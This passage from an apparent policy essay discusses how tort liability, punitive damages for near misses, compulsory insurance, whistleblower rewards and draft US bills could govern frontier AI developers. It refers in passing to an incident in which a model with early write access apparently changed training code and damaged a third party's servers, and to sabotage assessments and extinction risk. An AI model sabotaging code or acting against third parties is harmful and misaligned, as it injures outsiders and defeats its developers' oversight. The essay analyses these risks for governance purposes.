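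Regulation can be slow too. An article in Lawfare gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size. Developers may find ways to build smaller models with dangerous abilities, and by the time officials notice and update the rule, the technology may have changed again.

### Charging for the catastrophe that nearly happened

Weil's main proposal is aimed at harms too large to pay for. When a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the worse outcome. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as pulling the expected liability forward into cases where compensation is possible. The blog post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out the calculation:

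punitive damages = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, meaning the harm's size multiplied by its probability when the company took the risk. C_P / C_T is the plaintiff's share of the ordinary damages the company should have expected. E_P measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. E_P is 1 if halving the risk of the injury would also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if it would reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent. E_A is the average of this measure across all the harms a court could compensate.

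In an example Weil gave Filan, a model could cause either of two disasters. The odds are 1 in 10,000 that it kills a million people and 1 in 1 million that it wipes out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the smaller disaster and about 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies use, N is $81 billion. If the developer should have expected the model to do $1 billion of ordinary damage, the business that sues over $3 million in damage to its servers has a 0.3 percent share. If E_P equals E_A, its punitive award is 0.3 percent of N, or $243 million, which would easily justify the cost of the lawsuit.

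The result depends almost entirely on the chance of extinction:

| Chance of extinction | Expected uninsurable harm (N) | Punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $81 billion | $243 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $9 billion | $27 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $1.8 billion | $5.4 million |

A jury could not determine by experiment which row is right. Weil accepts that this is a "formidable epistemic challenge" but argues that it isn't unique to lawsuits, since regulators also have to estimate the risk and must then work out what to do about it. This is a fair reply, but a regulator can require a sabotage assessment without deciding whether the risk is one in a million or one in a hundred million.

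Weil also worries little about jurors' mistakes. Jurors already put a price on pain and suffering, and Weil told Filan that random errors don't matter much as long as juries aren't biased in one direction. This is less convincing for very large awards, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the correct award is $40 billion, but half of juries award $10 billion and half award $70 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $50 billion would pay only $30 billion on average.

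The economist Robin Hanson suggested using a formula to limit juries' discretion over punitive damages. The damages would rise with each item an accident matched on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that the formula's weights are arbitrary and that many items, such as whether a system was improving itself, are matters of degree.

Weil wants punitive awards even for ordinary carelessness, but existing law is a serious obstacle. State courts or legislatures could allow them, but they can't change the constitutional limits on their size. A punitive award of $243 million is 81 times the compensation, far above the Supreme Court's usual ninefold limit.

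The Court has sometimes counted harm that did not happen. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Almost all of Weil's award is for the danger to people outside the case.

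The scheme also works only if a near miss reaches court. Weil concedes that it can deter only the kinds of disaster that smaller incidents tend to precede. In the earlier worked example, only about one harm in ten led to a payment, so the developer would bear roughly a tenth of the uninsurable risk unless courts raised the awards further. In an economic model of AI products by Chen and co-authors, damages above the actual harm, such as these awards, can benefit society even if they discourage some research. But when developers in the model can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability can't produce the best outcome, and regulation can do better.

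### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay a judgment and give an insurer a financial stake in the developer's care. Weil suggests that a regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and let the developer use it only with enough coverage. An optimistic developer would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover the model. The insurer could ask for access logs and assessments before anyone was hurt, which no plaintiff can do.

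Weil told Filan that current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Weil would use punitive damages for risks above the amount a developer could show it was able to insure.

Insurers also base premiums only on what they expect to pay out. Weil notes that if companies aren't held liable for the harm they do, premiums stop reflecting the risk. A policy for the worked example would be cheap because victims rarely win. Compulsory insurance therefore helps when a company can't pay, but does little about harms that nobody traces.

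The Lawfare article proposes shared residual liability, under which frontier AI companies would be jointly responsible for damages that one of them could not cover. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. Each insures its own site for about $500 million, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Shared liability gives each company a reason to watch its competitors, but AI developers guard their secrets and would find it hard to see one another's internal use.

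### Penalties for hiding and rewards for telling

Insurance and larger damages do nothing about a breach that harms nobody. Someone who knows about such a breach has to report it, and the law could make it more expensive for the company to stay silent.

Suppose a developer has broken its framework and puts the chance of discovery at 5 percent. Under SB 53, lying about compliance carries the same $1 million maximum penalty as the breach. A developer that admits the breach may pay $1 million, while one that lies faces a 5 percent chance of paying $2 million, an expected cost of $100,000. Admitting the breach is cheaper only if the total penalty for a discovered cover-up is more than $20 million.

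A larger penalty for lying wouldn't reach a company that says nothing, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report breaches of their own frameworks. Legislators would first need to create that duty, and they should allow a short grace period so that a manager who finds an old breach isn't afraid to report it late. Federal proposals have moved partly in this direction. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* notes that a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would make even the smaller developers liable for knowingly false statements.

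The same draft would have set a national standard for protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Protection helps people who already want to report, but a reward could persuade someone who otherwise wouldn't, such as a member of the February safety team whose test had found no problem.

The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. Some evidence suggests that rewards work. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41 percent of those in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can share in the money recovered. Employees exposed 14 percent in other industries. The gap is large, though health care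 may differ in other ways.

Copying the SEC's percentages would not work under SB 53. The law's maximum penalty for a violation is too small to qualify for an award, and 30 percent of it would be only $300,000, less than many AI engineers stand to lose in stock. A state would need larger penalties or a fixed reward. It would also have to deal with false reports and with employees who wait for a breach to become more serious so they can collect a larger reward. Reducing the reward for late reports would help with the second problem. Even with these problems, a whistleblower could have told California about the early write access in February, three months before anyone was hurt.

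### Why rely on liability at all?

The best argument for liability is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so the developer's better knowledge of its own model is especially valuable. Weil wants a company with doubts about a model to decide for itself to wait six months for better tools, and doesn't believe Congress knows more about safety than OpenAI does.

Liability can also be lighter on careful companies, because a developer whose models harm nobody pays no damages. Weil compares liability with a carbon tax, which works because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage. But two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, so a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one.

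But developers have to want to use their knowledge. Weil gives the example of a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. Valuing each life at $10 million, the expected loss of life is $80 billion, nearly all of it borne by other people. The project is bad for society, but ordinary damages would not give the company a reason to drop it, because no plaintiff could sue after the disaster.

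*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that lawsuits should play a supporting role, while *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that they should lead. The argument about knowledge favors Weil's position on technical questions, such as how to stop a model from sabotaging code. It is much weaker for internal-use rules about simple facts. A government doesn't need to understand sabotage to require that a company finish its assessment before giving a model write access, or to send someone to check when the assessment was finished.

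Regulation and lawsuits can also work together. Weil doesn't oppose regulation, but wants any new law to say explicitly that it preserves the right to sue, because judges sometimes read regulation as replacing lawsuits.

### What the proposed laws would change

Several proposals since the Hugging Face attack are meant to make these lawsuits easier. The Future of Life Institute published a model state bill in July that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. It would probably not help a business with $3 million of damage. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, described in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026),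 would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, goes furthest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face might not have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew on June 27, and a missing log would matter less. But the rule would still work only if the victim is willing to sue and can trace the harm, and the company is able to pay.

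Other parts of the draft would do more to address hidden breaches. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. An evaluator at the company in February could have noticed that the model was already changing training code even though the sabotage assessment was missing. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections.

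The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. These orders could stop a model that threatens more damage than its developer could pay for. Most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law in June 2027, developers could use new models internally without most of these checks until December 2028.
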